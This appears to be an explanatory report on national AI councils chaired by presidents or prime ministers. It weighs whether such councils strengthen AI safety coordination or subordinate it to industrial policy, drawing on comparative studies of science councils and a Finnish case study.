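# AI councils chaired by presidents and prime ministers: do they strengthen safety coordination or subordinate it to industrial policy?

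## What a leader-chaired AI council is, and why its effect on safety is disputed

A leader-chaired council on artificial intelligence (AI) is a standing government body whose formal chair is the country's president or prime minister. The chair may be a head of state, such as the president of South Korea or the United States, or a head of government, such as the prime minister of Japan or Singapore. Governments have run such councils for science and technology for decades, and South Korea, Japan and Singapore set them up specifically for AI between 2024 and 2026. A council usually has a permanent staff, called a secretariat, that prepares its agenda and tracks its decisions.

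A recent example is Singapore's National AI Council, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced in his budget speech of 12 February 2026 and will chair himself. The announcement came in a chapter titled *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*. The council is to drive AI projects in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare, and Wong wanted the agencies for research, regulation and investment promotion to "pull in the same direction". He also promised clear rules for safe use, in a single sentence. The dispute over such councils is mostly about whether regulators and investment promoters should pull in the same direction.

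Digital Policy Alert's *Government established National AI Council to provide strategic direction* (2026) lists the Singapore body as an inter-ministerial committee. It is therefore a coordinating council, on which ministers sit to align their ministries. In October 2026, Canada chose an advisory council, which only gives advice. Ministers and departments "will remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The council's name includes the prime minister's title, but Mark Carney is not listed as a member.

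AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems by testing them, reporting incidents, placing binding duties on developers and keeping the systems under human control. Industrial policy means government action to build up chosen industries through funding, infrastructure, procurement or lighter rules. A public testing centre can serve both, by reducing accidents and reassuring the customers of local firms. The two conflict when a government has to decide whether to delay a product, or whether to burden a company it has just paid to attract.

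### The case for the top of government

Supporters begin with how governments divide their work. The industry ministry funds developers, the interior ministry deals with cyberattacks, the health ministry approves medical software and the defence ministry buys AI for its own use. A digital minister who wants all of them to accept the same testing rules has to persuade colleagues of equal rank, each with a reason to ask for an exemption. A president or a strong prime minister can overrule them. (The head of a fragile coalition often cannot, so the argument is better for some countries than for others.)

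A leader who chairs the council can also help fund an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The institute needs money for computing power and for staff whom technology companies also want to hire. It usually has no power to punish anyone, so its influence depends heavily on what it can find out, and that depends on its budget. The leader can settle a dispute with the finance ministry over that budget in one meeting.

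An emergency can also require powers held by different ministers. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down several hospitals' computers at once. The health minister cannot order the developer to withdraw the model, and the digital minister cannot send in the police. Subject to emergency law, a prime minister can reach everyone who has those powers in an hour. A council improves on phone calls from the prime minister only if it has met beforehand, so that the ministers know who may do what and the secretariat has written a plan.

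The last step concerns other countries, because dangerous models cross borders and promises between governments carry more weight when leaders make them. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and for a possible international oversight body. The call is not binding. It also shows that leaders can act together on safety without each chairing a council at home, so it supports the claim about leaders better than the claim about councils.

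Existing government practice gives the supporters some backing. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed its members on their "centre of government", the offices that serve the president or prime minister directly. Of the countries that replied, 92% named leading policies that cut across ministries as a priority for the centre, and in 23 of 26 the centre led on coordination. Only 61% coordinated broader implementation from the centre. A later OECD study, *Steering government through complexity*, lists care for long-term priorities among the centre's functions, which is where safety would belong. But the survey figures are about offices that coordinate policy every day, which differ from a council that a prime minister chairs a few times a year.

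As chair of Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi assigned tasks to named ministers in front of their colleagues at a meeting on 10 July 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's record, *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). The tasks included building a domestic platform for AI robots and turning sector strategies into concrete plans. Takaichi also promised to strengthen Japan's AI safety institute and to review the law so that the government could evaluate powerful models. Only a prime minister could have made all these commitments in one meeting, but Takaichi named no minister for the safety promises.

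### The case against

A leader's time is scarce. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), a study of American agencies with several goals, considers having a legislature or president take difficult decisions back from officials, but points out that this uses up the time that delegating was meant to save. When the leader stops attending, ministers start sending deputies, and the council loses what distinguished it from any other committee. Some governments appoint a full-time vice-chair to run the council between the leader's appearances. This keeps the work going, but the vice-chair cannot overrule a minister unless everyone believes that the leader would back the decision.

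Critics also worry about who attends. A council that promotes an industry needs people who know it, and they often have money in it. This creates a risk of capture, in which a public body is steered towards the interests, or the promotional goal, that it should also keep in check. Canada's council includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, alongside investors and executives such as Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare. Its remit covers both making AI safer and "fostering national champions". Mixed membership doesn't prove capture, and a government that excluded developers would know less about the systems it wanted to control. But a leader's council is a valuable target for capture because its members have close access to the person making decisions.

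A new leader can abolish a council that a predecessor created. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had disappeared by the end of that period, and that changes of political control were a main cause. A companion study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), showed that agencies insulated from presidential control last longer than others. A council chaired by the president has almost no such insulation.

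Some American evidence points the other way. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, note that presidents created the National Security Agency and the Peace Corps by executive order, and both still exist. *Executive action that lasts*, a study of orders from 1937 to 2021, reports that later presidents never formally revoked most of them. Orders that immediately moved staff or assets were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked. So a council that already has staff and funding may have better prospects than one that has only issued a strategy. But a council can stop working without its order being formally revoked, because a successor who wants to be rid of it can just stop calling meetings.

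A leader's authority can help or hurt safety, which is perhaps the most awkward point for supporters of these councils. A prime minister who can make a reluctant industry ministry accept safety tests can also tell the testers to hurry up. An independent regulator makes and enforces rules without taking instructions on individual cases from the ministers who promote the industry. It is protected from the leader but lacks the leader's backing. Which arrangement is better for safety depends on what leaders usually want.

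### One goal that can be counted and one that cannot

The theory comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach whatever was on the test and neglect curiosity, writing and creative thinking, which no standard exam measures well. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if test scores measured basic skills perfectly.

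In simple form the model has an employer and a worker with two tasks. The worker decides how much attention to give to each, t₁ and t₂, and grows more reluctant as the total rises. The employer benefits from both but can see only t₁, perhaps with some error, and so can offer a bonus only on task 1. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more work on task 1, and B₂ the value of a little more on task 2. Let k be the amount of work that leaves task 2 for each unit added to task 1. The best bonus is then proportional to

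B₁ − k × B₂

which is the value of the extra visible work minus the value of the invisible work that it drives out. The noisier the measure, and the more the worker dislikes risk, the smaller the bonus should be. If attention moves one for one between the tasks, k equals 1. If the employer also wants the work divided so that a further hour is worth the same on either side, B₁ equals B₂ and the best bonus is zero. A plain salary beats payment by results. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly without a bonus, and a worker on a salary has no reason to resist the employer's wishes about how to divide it.

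A council can be treated as the worker and voters as the employer. In this example, which uses invented figures, the council has ten days of attention a year to divide between winning investment and preventing accidents. For either task, the first day is worth $100 million to the country, the second $90 million, and so on down to $10 million for the tenth. Voters see all of the investment but notice only a fifth of the prevented accidents, and they reward the leader for what they notice.

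| Days on investment | Days on accidents | Gain from investment won | Losses from accidents avoided | Real total | Total that voters credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 480 |
| 7 | 3 | 490 | 270 | 760 | 544 |
| 9 | 1 | 540 | 100 | 640 | 560 |
| 10 | 0 | 550 | 0 | 550 | 550 |

An even split of the ten days between investment and accidents is best for the country, but the leader gets the most credit by spending nine days on investment and one on accidents. The ninth day on investment earns the leader 20 million in credit, while a second day on accidents would earn 18 million, even though it is worth 90 million to the country. Compared with the even split, the leader's choice raises credit by 80 million and lowers real value by 160 million, without any corruption or lobbying.

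In the same example, if better incident reporting let voters see half of the avoided losses instead of a fifth, the leader's best choice would become seven days and three, which would recover 120 of the lost 160 million. Holmstrom and Milgrom's first remedy, removing the bonus, is hardly possible in politics, since nobody can instruct an electorate to stop caring about jobs. Their second is to give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure ones to another, who works under weaker incentives. An independent regulator roughly fills that second role. Holmstrom and Milgrom admitted that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks, and called the analysis a first pass.

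If work on safety makes promotion easier, k is negative, and rewarding promotion also encourages safety work. Wong's hope that Singapore can be a "trusted hub" rests on something like this, since trust might attract firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom require that the tasks make each other easier for the person who does them; it is not enough that the country gains more from having both. In practice, the condition would be met if investors came because a country's tests were strict, since a day spent on safety would then raise the investment figures, but not if they came because the tests were quick.

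Biber applied the argument to government. American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration both to encourage flying and to keep it safe, and agencies throughout the federal government have similar pairs of duties. Biber predicts that agencies will fall short on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with goals that are easy to measure. This can happen without regulatory capture, even when officials share the legislature's aims, if the legislature cannot be sure that they do and judges them by results it can count. AI councils often have such a pair of goals. *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, lists the Japanese body's jobs as promoting AI research, guiding investment and supporting ethical governance.

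*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) found only partial support for the idea that agencies sacrifice regulation when they combine it with other work. It compared 144 US agencies using the scores out of 100 that the White House budget office gave their programmes between 2002 and 2008 for meeting their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, against 56.9 for the rest, and a gap of about 9.5 points remained after allowing for budgets and political leaning. But the 38 did about equally badly on both kinds of work, scoring 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. If they had been sacrificing regulation to promotion, the regulatory score should have been clearly lower. Carrigan concluded that mixing duties blurs an agency's goals, but can still be the better choice where the tasks need close coordination. This weakens the critics' case only in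 part, because scores for meeting stated goals are not well suited to detecting neglect of unmeasured work.

Instead of splitting the tasks, a government can have one agency watch another, and Biber describes a range of ways to do this. At the mild end, the watcher comments on decisions and relies on persuasion, as an AI safety institute does when it tests a model that it cannot block. At the strict end, the watcher can stop the decision, but this brings delay and litigation. Biber notes that checks the president personally enforces, such as the budget office's review of new regulations, use up the president's time. A safety check that works only when the leader steps in is therefore limited by the leader's lack of time, which also weakens the council.

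### Four measures

Four measures turn the dispute into something that a council's record can inform.

"Meetings" means how many times the full council met in a year and whether the leader chaired those meetings. Sessions of subcommittees, working groups or the secretariat do not count, because they could happen without a leader-chaired council.

Follow-through is the extent to which decisions became budgets, rules or actions that an outsider can verify. A line in the next budget, a regulation in force or an institute with staff counts as follow-through, but a published strategy does not.

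The comparison between safety and industrial promotion covers the money a council committed to each goal, the binding decisions it made and the ministers it put in charge. Cases where the two goals conflicted and one had to give way are the most informative, but they are rare in public records.

Survival after a change of leader covers whether the council still existed, still met and continued its safety work under the successor. An opposition victory is a harder test than a handover within one party.

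| Measure | Finding that would support a leader's council | Finding that would support its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Regular plenary meetings with the leader present, continuing after the launch year | Long gaps, or a deputy in the chair |
| Follow-through | Safety decisions that became budgets, rules or tests | Strategies and announcements with nothing to verify |
| Safety against promotion | Cases where the leader made an economic ministry accept a safety measure | Money and deadlines for promotion, general principles for safety |
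| Survival after a change of leader | Safety duties that outlasted a change of governing party | Abolition, renaming or silence under the successor |

The four measures have to be read together. A council that meets every month and carries out all its decisions does well on the first two, but if nearly all those decisions promote industry, it is the outcome critics fear most, because the leader's full authority then backs the goal that needed checking. An idle council does less damage, though a government may present it as a substitute for a regulator. Supporters therefore need good results on all four measures, or at least on the first three while the same leader is in office. Either an idle council or one that energetically promotes industry would support the critics' case, but the remedies differ. An idle council needs a stronger secretariat or a more interested chair, and either change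 would make the other kind worse.

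## What studies of many science and technology councils found

Finland has had a council for science policy since 1963 and South Korea since 1973, and by 2017 most rich countries had a similar body, some chaired by the prime minister. Researchers have compared these councils across countries several times. The comparisons are relevant to the supporters' main claim, that ministers work together when the leader presides, but they do not measure safety.

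### Fourteen councils in twelve countries

The most detailed comparison is *National Research and Innovation Councils as an Instrument of Innovation Governance* (Schwaag Serger, Wise and Arnold, 2015), published by Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency. It describes 14 councils in 12 countries across Europe, North America and Asia. The researchers used documents and websites for all 14 councils, and studied eight of the countries more closely, adding interviews. They say they did not evaluate the councils' impact. They counted a council as successful if it could influence policy, and they asked people who knew it how it worked.

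The study draws on responses from ten people, six of whom chaired, sat on or worked for one of the councils. Its contact for South Korea was a Danish innovation counsellor in Seoul, who answered by email, and it lists no interviewee for Japan or China. The study is therefore stronger on European and Canadian advisory bodies than on the Asian councils that most resemble the new AI councils.

A prime minister or premier chaired or co-chaired four of the 14, in Finland, Japan, China and South Korea. Schwaag Serger and colleagues concluded that a council needs more than a prime minister in the chair to have an impact. They thought it needs some tie to the top of government, which the leader's chairmanship can provide. It also needs expertise that ministers respect, a remit broad enough to matter, money for its own analysis and a government willing to act on its advice. In Finland, the prime minister's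 chairmanship gave the council legitimacy but did not ensure that ministries followed its advice, and evaluators found in 2014 that the council had lost influence.

This result counts against the idea that a leader's presence is enough to make a council effective, but it leaves open whether the council would have done worse without the leader.

### Why ministers keep their own priorities

The study is more pessimistic about coordination. It found that councils have only a limited ability to make ministries act together, and called it somewhat naive to expect agreement from "gathering the right people around the table". The interviews suggested that ministries clash because council members have competing duties, which is harder to fix than a lack of communication. Members usually know that they ought to coordinate, but their main job is elsewhere, and that job is often why they have a seat.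 A finance minister, for example, remains responsible for the state budget while on the council.

An industry minister on an AI council is in the same position. The minister may agree at a meeting that developers should test their systems, then return to a ministry whose staff, budget and reputation depend on attracting those developers. The leader can overrule such a minister, but only on one decision at a time. To coordinate routinely, a council needs ministries to keep handing over some of their power. The OECD warned in 2009 that this takes a lot of ministers' time and a lasting agreement between parties that the subject matters.

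China's leading group for science, technology and education shows what can happen when the leader has other work to do. According to a 2013 *Science* article by Cao and three co-authors, quoted by Schwaag Serger and colleagues, the premier formally chaired the group, but a vice-premier or state councillor usually led it, and it had too few staff and little incentive to coordinate. It had never issued an official document in its own name. When the disease SARS spread in early 2003, researchers worked under separate civilian and military, central and local authorities, and could not respond in time. A leader's council is supposed to be most useful in this kind of emergency. Accounts of the group's influence on the budget differ. Cao and the others put it outside the budget process, but several experts told the researchers in the Swedish study that it played a significant part in setting the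 overall science budget.

Japan's science council had more resources. The prime minister chaired it, it was supposed to meet every month and its secretariat had about 100 staff. Yet Yuko Harayama, one of its two full-time members, said in 2013 that for two or three years it had "just waited for related ministries to form a budget and submit it". To remedy this, the council proposed funding programmes across ministries itself. That approach replaces persuasion with money, and money for shared projects is much easier to offer for research than for restrictions.

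The countries that most need coordination also seem to find it hardest to get from a council. When ministries have strong reasons to act independently, their ministers still have those reasons when they meet as a council. Some of the experts that Schwaag Serger and colleagues interviewed also said that councils tend to propose gradual reforms and rarely drive radical change. This would matter more for a council that had to create a new regulator against a ministry's wishes than for one that only had to keep existing safety rules consistent with each other.

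### Four kinds of council

These councils are hard to judge partly because they do different jobs under similar names. In 2009 the OECD compared eight of them while reviewing Chile's innovation council, and sorted them into three types. In the joint planning type, the government uses the council as a kind of ministry of innovation spanning the actual ministries, and its members draw up plans together. In the coordination type, ministries keep their own plans and use the council to align them. In the advice type, the council recommends and the government decides.

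Schwaag Serger and colleagues suggested adding a fourth type, the "platform for interaction". Such a council has no clear mandate and little money to analyse, coordinate or plan. It lets a president, prime minister or minister hear regularly from business leaders, professors and sometimes trade unions. The researchers thought the American president's council of science advisers was closer to this than to a definitive source of advice. The OECD later took up the idea, calling it a "sounding board".

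The joint planning and coordination types are both coordinating councils, and the advice type is an advisory council. A platform can look like either, especially when the leader is photographed at its meetings. A leader could chair any of the four types, so knowing who chairs a council reveals little about what it can do for safety. In a joint planning council, the plan determines how much priority safety gets, and the leader's authority backs the whole plan. On a platform, the leader hears from whoever is invited. Supporters of AI councils usually have the coordination type in mind, and the Swedish study found the greatest gap between hopes and results in that type.

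In the Swedish sample, purely advisory councils were mostly European and North American, while the Asian councils had clear mandates to plan and coordinate. Governments may not think of advisory councils as tools for coordination. A survey of research policies by the European Commission and the OECD (EC-OECD, 2025) lists advisory councils under "strategic policy intelligence", alongside scoreboards and forecasting exercises. Coordination between ministries is a separate, less frequent category.

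### A more favourable account from Cambridge

Döme and O'Sullivan (2023) are more favourable in *Governance of research and innovation*, a short policy brief from the University of Cambridge that compares how 11 countries divide research and innovation between ministries. They wrote that some high-level councils, including those of Finland and Japan, work well, especially when the prime minister chairs them or they sit at cabinet level, because the leader brings political legitimacy and the power to set research priorities. This seems to contradict the Swedish finding, and the two do differ in tone on Finland.

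The two publications disagree less than they first seem to. Döme and O'Sullivan also wrote that coordination of innovation policy across ministries is currently insufficient in the countries they compared, which include Finland and Japan. Their brief draws mostly on earlier reviews, several by the OECD, so it adds little independent evidence about how either council performed. Together, the two publications suggest that a prime minister can help a council choose priorities without getting ministries to work together on them.

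This distinction matters for safety. A list of research priorities usually comes with money, and most ministries can find something in it for themselves. A rule that AI developers must test their systems before release gives the industry ministry nothing it wants and may drive away an investor. The Cambridge praise is for success at tasks like setting research priorities, and there is no obvious reason to expect that success to carry over to safety rules.

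The OECD's *Governance of science and technology policies*, which draws on 13 case studies, also lists commitment at the highest level of government among the conditions that help science policies succeed. A leader can show this commitment without chairing a council, for example by giving an agency a budget and defending it in cabinet. The finding therefore fits a leader's council and an independent agency with the leader's support about equally well.

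### Councils on paper and councils that meet

In a survey of its 35 member countries, the OECD (2018) found research and innovation councils in 31. Of these, 28 had a mandate to give advice and 23 to develop priorities, but only 15 were supposed to coordinate policy, and only seven had any say in allocating budgets. Follow-through is easiest to check where a council controls money, so it would be hard to assess for most of these councils even with good records. Representatives of private companies sat on councils in 26 countries, while members of civil society, such as trade unions and charities, did so in only 15. The people most likely to raise risks to the public were therefore represented less often than business, though this does not show that companies captured the councils.

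The count of 31 also includes councils that had stopped meeting. According to the OECD, Luxembourg's committee had not met since 2014, and Portugal's two main councils had not met since 2015. A government that wanted to appear to have a national council could keep listing an inactive one, and a survey of mandates would not show that it had stopped meeting.

Schwaag Serger and colleagues warned that a new prime minister might dislike a council "simply because it was appointed by its predecessor", but gave no figures for how often this happens. Canada soon provided an example. They had described its Science, Technology and Innovation Council, created in 2007, as credible and influential, partly because its advice to the government was confidential. Canada changed government in late 2015, and the OECD reported in 2018 that the science minister was replacing the council with a more open and transparent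 one. The confidentiality they had praised had become a reason for the change. Their only Canadian interviewee was the council's chairman, which may help to explain the praise.

The question matters more for a leader's council, because its authority depends so much on one person. Records of actual meetings would help to answer it, but the comparisons contain few. The table shows what the Swedish study recorded for four councils. It leaves out Brazil's National Council of Science and Technology and Turkey's former Supreme Council for Science and Technology because the Swedish study covered neither country, the OECD survey reported no meetings of Turkey's council, and Brazil is not an OECD member.

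| Council | Leader's role | Meetings on record |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Innovation Platform | Prime minister chaired | Existed from 2003 to 2010; no dates or number of meetings |
| Germany, Innovation Dialogue | Chancellor attended; head of the engineering academy chaired | September 2010, April 2011, February and October 2012, March 2013, October 2014, April 2015 |
| Japan, Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Prime minister chaired | Stated rhythm of once a month |
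| South Korea, National Science and Technology Council | Prime minister co-chaired from 2013 | Stated rhythm of three or four a year |

Only the German entry gives both a planned meeting frequency and the dates of actual meetings. The Innovation Dialogue met once or twice a year, as planned, but 19 months passed between its meetings in March 2013 and October 2014. A federal election took place during that gap, although Angela Merkel remained chancellor. If such a pause could coincide with an election that kept the same chancellor, an AI council might well stop meeting for a time after one that brought in a different party.

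The Dutch Innovation Platform, chaired by Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende, copied much from the Finnish model. Its members included the ministers of education and economic affairs, it had the formal status of a cabinet committee, and its purpose was to get policy carried out. It existed only while Balkenende was prime minister and ended in 2010, the year he left office. The country's advisory council on science and technology, which had ten independent members and a staff of 11, continued after that. By 2015, the council and its predecessors had existed for more than 50 years. The timing doesn't prove that Balkenende's departure ended the platform, but it is what one would expect if a council chaired by a prime minister depends in practice on that prime minister.

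LATINNO's *National Council of Science and Technology*, an entry in a database of Latin American institutions, lists 27 members for Brazil's council, 13 of them ministers. Besides proposing and evaluating policy, the council may give its opinion on proposals that could harm the national science and technology policy. Giving an AI council a similar role would invite it to object to the safety rules it was supposed to coordinate.

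### Independence and influence

If a leader's council tends to follow the leader, an independent council is the obvious alternative, but recent work suggests that independence has drawbacks too. *Governing with Evidence* (Pichler, König and Wagner, 2026) brings together studies of advisory councils and systems in several European countries, South Africa and the European Union. The histories of the Spanish and Austrian councils seem at first to support opposite conclusions.

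In the same collection, Enric Banda and Luis Sanz-Menéndez describe a Spanish council created in 1986. A minister chaired it, and it brought together experts, trade unions, employers and the senior officials who ran science policy. A 2011 law made the council independent, removed the officials and let the members elect their own president. Banda and Sanz-Menéndez conclude that the council then lost influence because it no longer had a direct connection to the people who wrote policy. It evidently has little effect, even though it still meets about every two months and the minister came to almost every meeting until about 2024. Its only compulsory task is to give a non-binding opinion on each new national research plan. Nobody tracks what becomes of its recommendations, and Banda and Sanz-Menéndez know of no regional government that has ever asked for its advice.

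Austria moved towards independence as well, and there Rupert Pichler found that influence grew. A broad council set up in 1981 had almost no visible effect because it had so little capacity. Its successor of 2000 had its own staff and eventually its own legal status, and it lasted more than 20 years before the government merged it with another body in 2023. (Pichler is a senior official in Austria's innovation ministry and sits on the merged council's supervisory board, so this is partly an insider's verdict.)

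Resources may explain much of the difference. Austria gave its council independence, staff and a budget. Spain removed the officials from its council and gave it no money to commission analysis, so the members depend on unpaid effort. If resources do matter this much, an advisory AI council with neither ministers nor researchers of its own would have the weaknesses of both models. The editors of the collection think that very high or very low independence can make a council less relevant, but they acknowledge that the studies yield no general evidence and do not settle whether governments take up the advice they receive.

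Closeness to the leader can affect what advisers are willing to raise. Canada's council answered only questions from the prime minister or cabinet members. Howard Alper, its chairman, thought this explained its success, because earlier advisory bodies had drifted into advocacy, and "when that happens, PM and Cabinet members tune out". The Dutch advisory council was free to offer unrequested advice but seldom did, since ministers rarely welcomed it. This is a serious drawback for AI safety, because a council that waits for questions will not warn ministers about dangers they haven't thought to ask about, and those warnings may be the most useful.

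Germany's Expert Commission for Research and Innovation gets a public response from the government without having the chancellor as its chair. It has six academic members, reports directly to the chancellor, and had a budget of about €550,000 a year for commissioning studies. The commission publishes its report in February, and the law that created it requires the government to reply publicly. The government answers in parliament a few months later, and every second year it must also answer in writing. It can reject the advice, but it must do so openly. An AI safety institute could have the same right to a reply, which would not depend on whether the leader attended meetings.

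### Why these studies cannot settle the question

There is still little cross-country research on councils. Cevallos and Merino-Moreno (2022), in *Collegial Forms of Implementation of Directionality in National Innovation Strategies*, noted that there is little evidence on how councils and national strategies shape each other. Their 2020 index maps and classifies national councils by structure, which helps in finding similar councils to compare but can't show whether any of them changed what a ministry did.

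It is difficult to decide what counts as a council. Schwaag Serger and colleagues described three in Germany, whereas Döme and O'Sullivan recorded that Germany had no high-level policy council. The Cambridge brief also has a question mark for the advisory level in Denmark and Switzerland, though the Swedish study records a council in each. A council can also change substantially while keeping its name. A presidential decree created Chile's council in 2005, and by the time of the 2022 study it had gone through five stages, each with its own membership and mandate. It could be counted as one council that survived or, just as accurately, as five that did not.

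A more serious problem is that these councils' features occur together. In the Swedish sample, the four councils with a head of government as chair or co-chair were also the four in which ministers sat as full members, and all four had a mandate to coordinate. If they had been more influential than the rest, it would have been impossible to tell whether the chair, the ministers or the mandate was responsible. Statistics cannot separate these effects with only four cases, in political systems as different as Finland's and China's.

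The OECD survey also did not examine whether ministries cooperated better or worse in the four countries without a council (Ireland, Italy, Norway and New Zealand) than in the other 31. Schwaag Serger and colleagues picked countries for closer study partly because their councils had a long history, a bias that tends to leave out councils that failed early. Their study mentions the Dutch platform, which lasted seven years, only in passing in its profile of the older advisory council.

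Governments that are keen to promote technology are more likely to create a council and have their leader chair it. Critics expect countries with such councils to spend heavily on industry and little on safety, but this pattern could appear even if the councils had no effect, because the spending may reflect what those governments already wanted. Councils can also look worse than they are because governments whose ministries quarrel have the most reason to create a coordinating body. Researchers will therefore often find poor coordination that the council did not cause.

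The studies judge councils by the standards of innovation policy. The Swedish study starts from a 2009 OECD list of 13 functions, including allocating resources and "enhancing the profile of research and innovation". None is about preventing harm, unless "guiding agents towards socially desirable goals" is read very broadly. A council could therefore score well on this list while ignoring safety.

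Following one council through several governments avoids some of these difficulties, because the country and its ministries stay roughly the same while the leader changes. Unlike a comparison of many councils at one point in time, it can show whether a council's influence rose and fell with the chair's interest. It cannot rule out other causes, however, such as the economic crisis that drew attention away from science policy at the time of Spain's 2011 reform.

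## Finland: a prime minister's council that gained and lost influence

Finland's prime minister has chaired a national council on research since 1963. In the 1990s and early 2000s, foreign observers often partly credited the council for Finland's success in high technology, and the Netherlands, Estonia and Iceland drew on its design. By 2014, the people who knew it best thought it mattered far less than it once had. Because the prime minister chaired the council throughout, that role alone cannot explain either its rise or its decline.

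### From science policy to innovation policy

The council began as a science council based on a Swedish model, according to *Tutkimus- ja innovaationeuvoston toiminnan ja vaikuttavuuden arviointi* (Pelkonen, Nieminen and Lehenkari, 2014), an evaluation for the Finnish government. At first, ministers and the heads of the state's scientific committees met there to discuss research and the principles for funding it. Technology became a policy field of its own around 1980. In 1982 the government resolved to raise spending on research and development (R&D) from 1.2% of GDP to more than 2% by 1990, and in 1983 it created Tekes, an agency that funds new technology. To steer science and technology together, it replaced the science council with the Science and Technology Policy Council in 1987.

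The new body kept the same basic form for more than 25 years. The ministers of education and of economic affairs were its vice-chairs, and the finance minister had a seat. The other members included the heads of Tekes and of the Academy of Finland, which funds university research, as well as professors, company representatives and a trade unionist. Governments also added "sector ministers", who were mainly responsible for other fields. The council had two of them until 1999, then four, and up to six from 2011. In 2009 it became the Research and Innovation Council, because the government had added innovation policy to its work. By then, a full meeting would have included 28 people.

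The secretariat consisted of two planners until 2006, when a secretary-general joined them. All three were based in the vice-chairs' two ministries, and the council had no money of its own to commission studies.

### How its advice reached the budget

The council was a coordinating body, since the law required it to align research policy across the government and ministers sat on it. But it could only advise, so anything it achieved came through later decisions by the cabinet, a ministry or a funding agency.

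The secretariat set the agenda, gathered background papers and wrote the reports. Each item went first to two subcommittees, one for science under the education minister and one for technology under the economy minister, so the prime minister heard a question after both had discussed it. In earlier years a smaller working committee handled the points on which the two still disagreed. About every three years the council published a review of research policy, with guidelines and recommended funding.

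The 1990 review directly influenced government policy by introducing the idea of a national innovation system, which holds that new products depend on how well companies, universities and public funders work together. Finland was the first country to turn this academic idea into policy. The cabinet approved the review in August 1991, during a severe recession, and ten months later the ministers responsible for economic policy made the idea a starting point for their work.

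The best example of the government following the council's advice came between 1997 and 1999, when it added more than 3 billion marks (about €500 million) to public research funding from the sale of state-owned companies. The council planned how to spend the money, and the government carried out the plan as proposed. It probably helped that the money was new. No ministry had to give up part of its own budget, so the plan hardly tested the prime minister's authority.

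Ministers had practical reasons to attend the council. Some told Pelkonen and colleagues that they used it to try out an idea and gather support before taking it to the cabinet. Ministries may have used it similarly. Party manifestos rarely mentioned research, and the council was a way to get it onto the prime minister's agenda. One politician remembered the meetings as the best of their time as a minister. These interviews mostly concern the years after 2005, but the same reasons probably applied earlier.

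Pelkonen (2006), in *The problem of integrated innovation policy*, examined whether the council could coordinate innovation policy across the government. The council met 53 times between 1987 and 2003. Twenty of those meetings had no sector minister present, and only 12 had more than one. Even at its most influential, the council mostly connected the prime minister with two ministries and the agencies they funded. That was enough to plan research spending, but an AI safety council would also need the ministers for health, policing and defence, and in Finland those were the ministers who stayed away.

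### What the evaluators found in 2014

The education and economy ministries commissioned the evaluation in 2013. The evaluators worked at VTT, a state research centre that had always had a seat on the council, so they were not outsiders. They recommended leaving the non-ministers' seats much as they were but were critical on most other points.

They carried out 32 interviews, nine of them with politicians, and read the minutes of the council and its subcommittees, which list the topics but record little of the discussion. They also compared the council with those of Denmark, Austria and the Netherlands, and sent a questionnaire to 1,026 people in universities, companies, ministries, parliament and elsewhere, of whom 473 replied.

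Of those who rated the council, 18% thought it had been very significant over its whole existence, but only 5% thought so of the previous five years. Among the 31 people who knew it very well, the shares were 55% and 10%. That group is small, and respondents were judging the 1990s from memory, which may have flattered the council, but the interviews also suggested that its influence had declined. Almost 60% still thought it had been at least significant in recent years, and 62% thought it had a large effect on state research funding. Only about a quarter thought ministries were putting its guidelines into practice well.

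Pelkonen and colleagues found several causes for the council's loss of influence. The recession had made research a lower priority for ministers. The council had also moved too close to the education and economy ministries, which employed its staff and supplied most of its agenda. Many items arrived almost finished, and one interviewee complained that officials learn to use such a body as a rubber stamp. Other ministries brought it no business, and a network of officials from every ministry, which should have filled that gap, was barely working. Another interviewee described "turf battles" between the education, economy and finance ministries and the Prime Minister's Office, the sort of conflict a leader's council is supposed to end.

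More than 80% of respondents wanted the council to have a stronger position within the government. The evaluators thought that moving the secretariat to the Prime Minister's Office would probably emphasize the council's political weight and its role across ministries. But they doubted that individual changes, such as new posts, would be enough, because the council's position depended largely on how much importance the prime minister and other ministers gave it. This matters for the design of AI councils because a law can make the prime minister the chair but cannot ensure that the prime minister takes an interest in the council's work.

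They nevertheless wanted the prime minister to keep the chair, because this gave the council authority and ensured that the head of government thought about research regularly. They proposed cutting the number of ministers to six or seven and letting senior officials stand in for absent ones. They also wanted more staff, a budget for independent studies and systematic checks on whether ministries followed the guidelines. They thought a council independent of the government could criticise policy more freely but would struggle to be heard, so they suggested adding a separate expert panel if ministers wanted independent advice.

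In their Swedish comparison, Schwaag Serger and colleagues later repeated the finding that a prime minister's chairmanship is not enough. But they relied on this evaluation and thanked Pelkonen for advice, so their work does not independently confirm the finding.

### Later governments and the 4% target

Since 2005 the council's term has matched parliament's, so each new government has to appoint a new council. The evaluators studied a council whose term ended in April 2015, which left it about a year to act on their advice.

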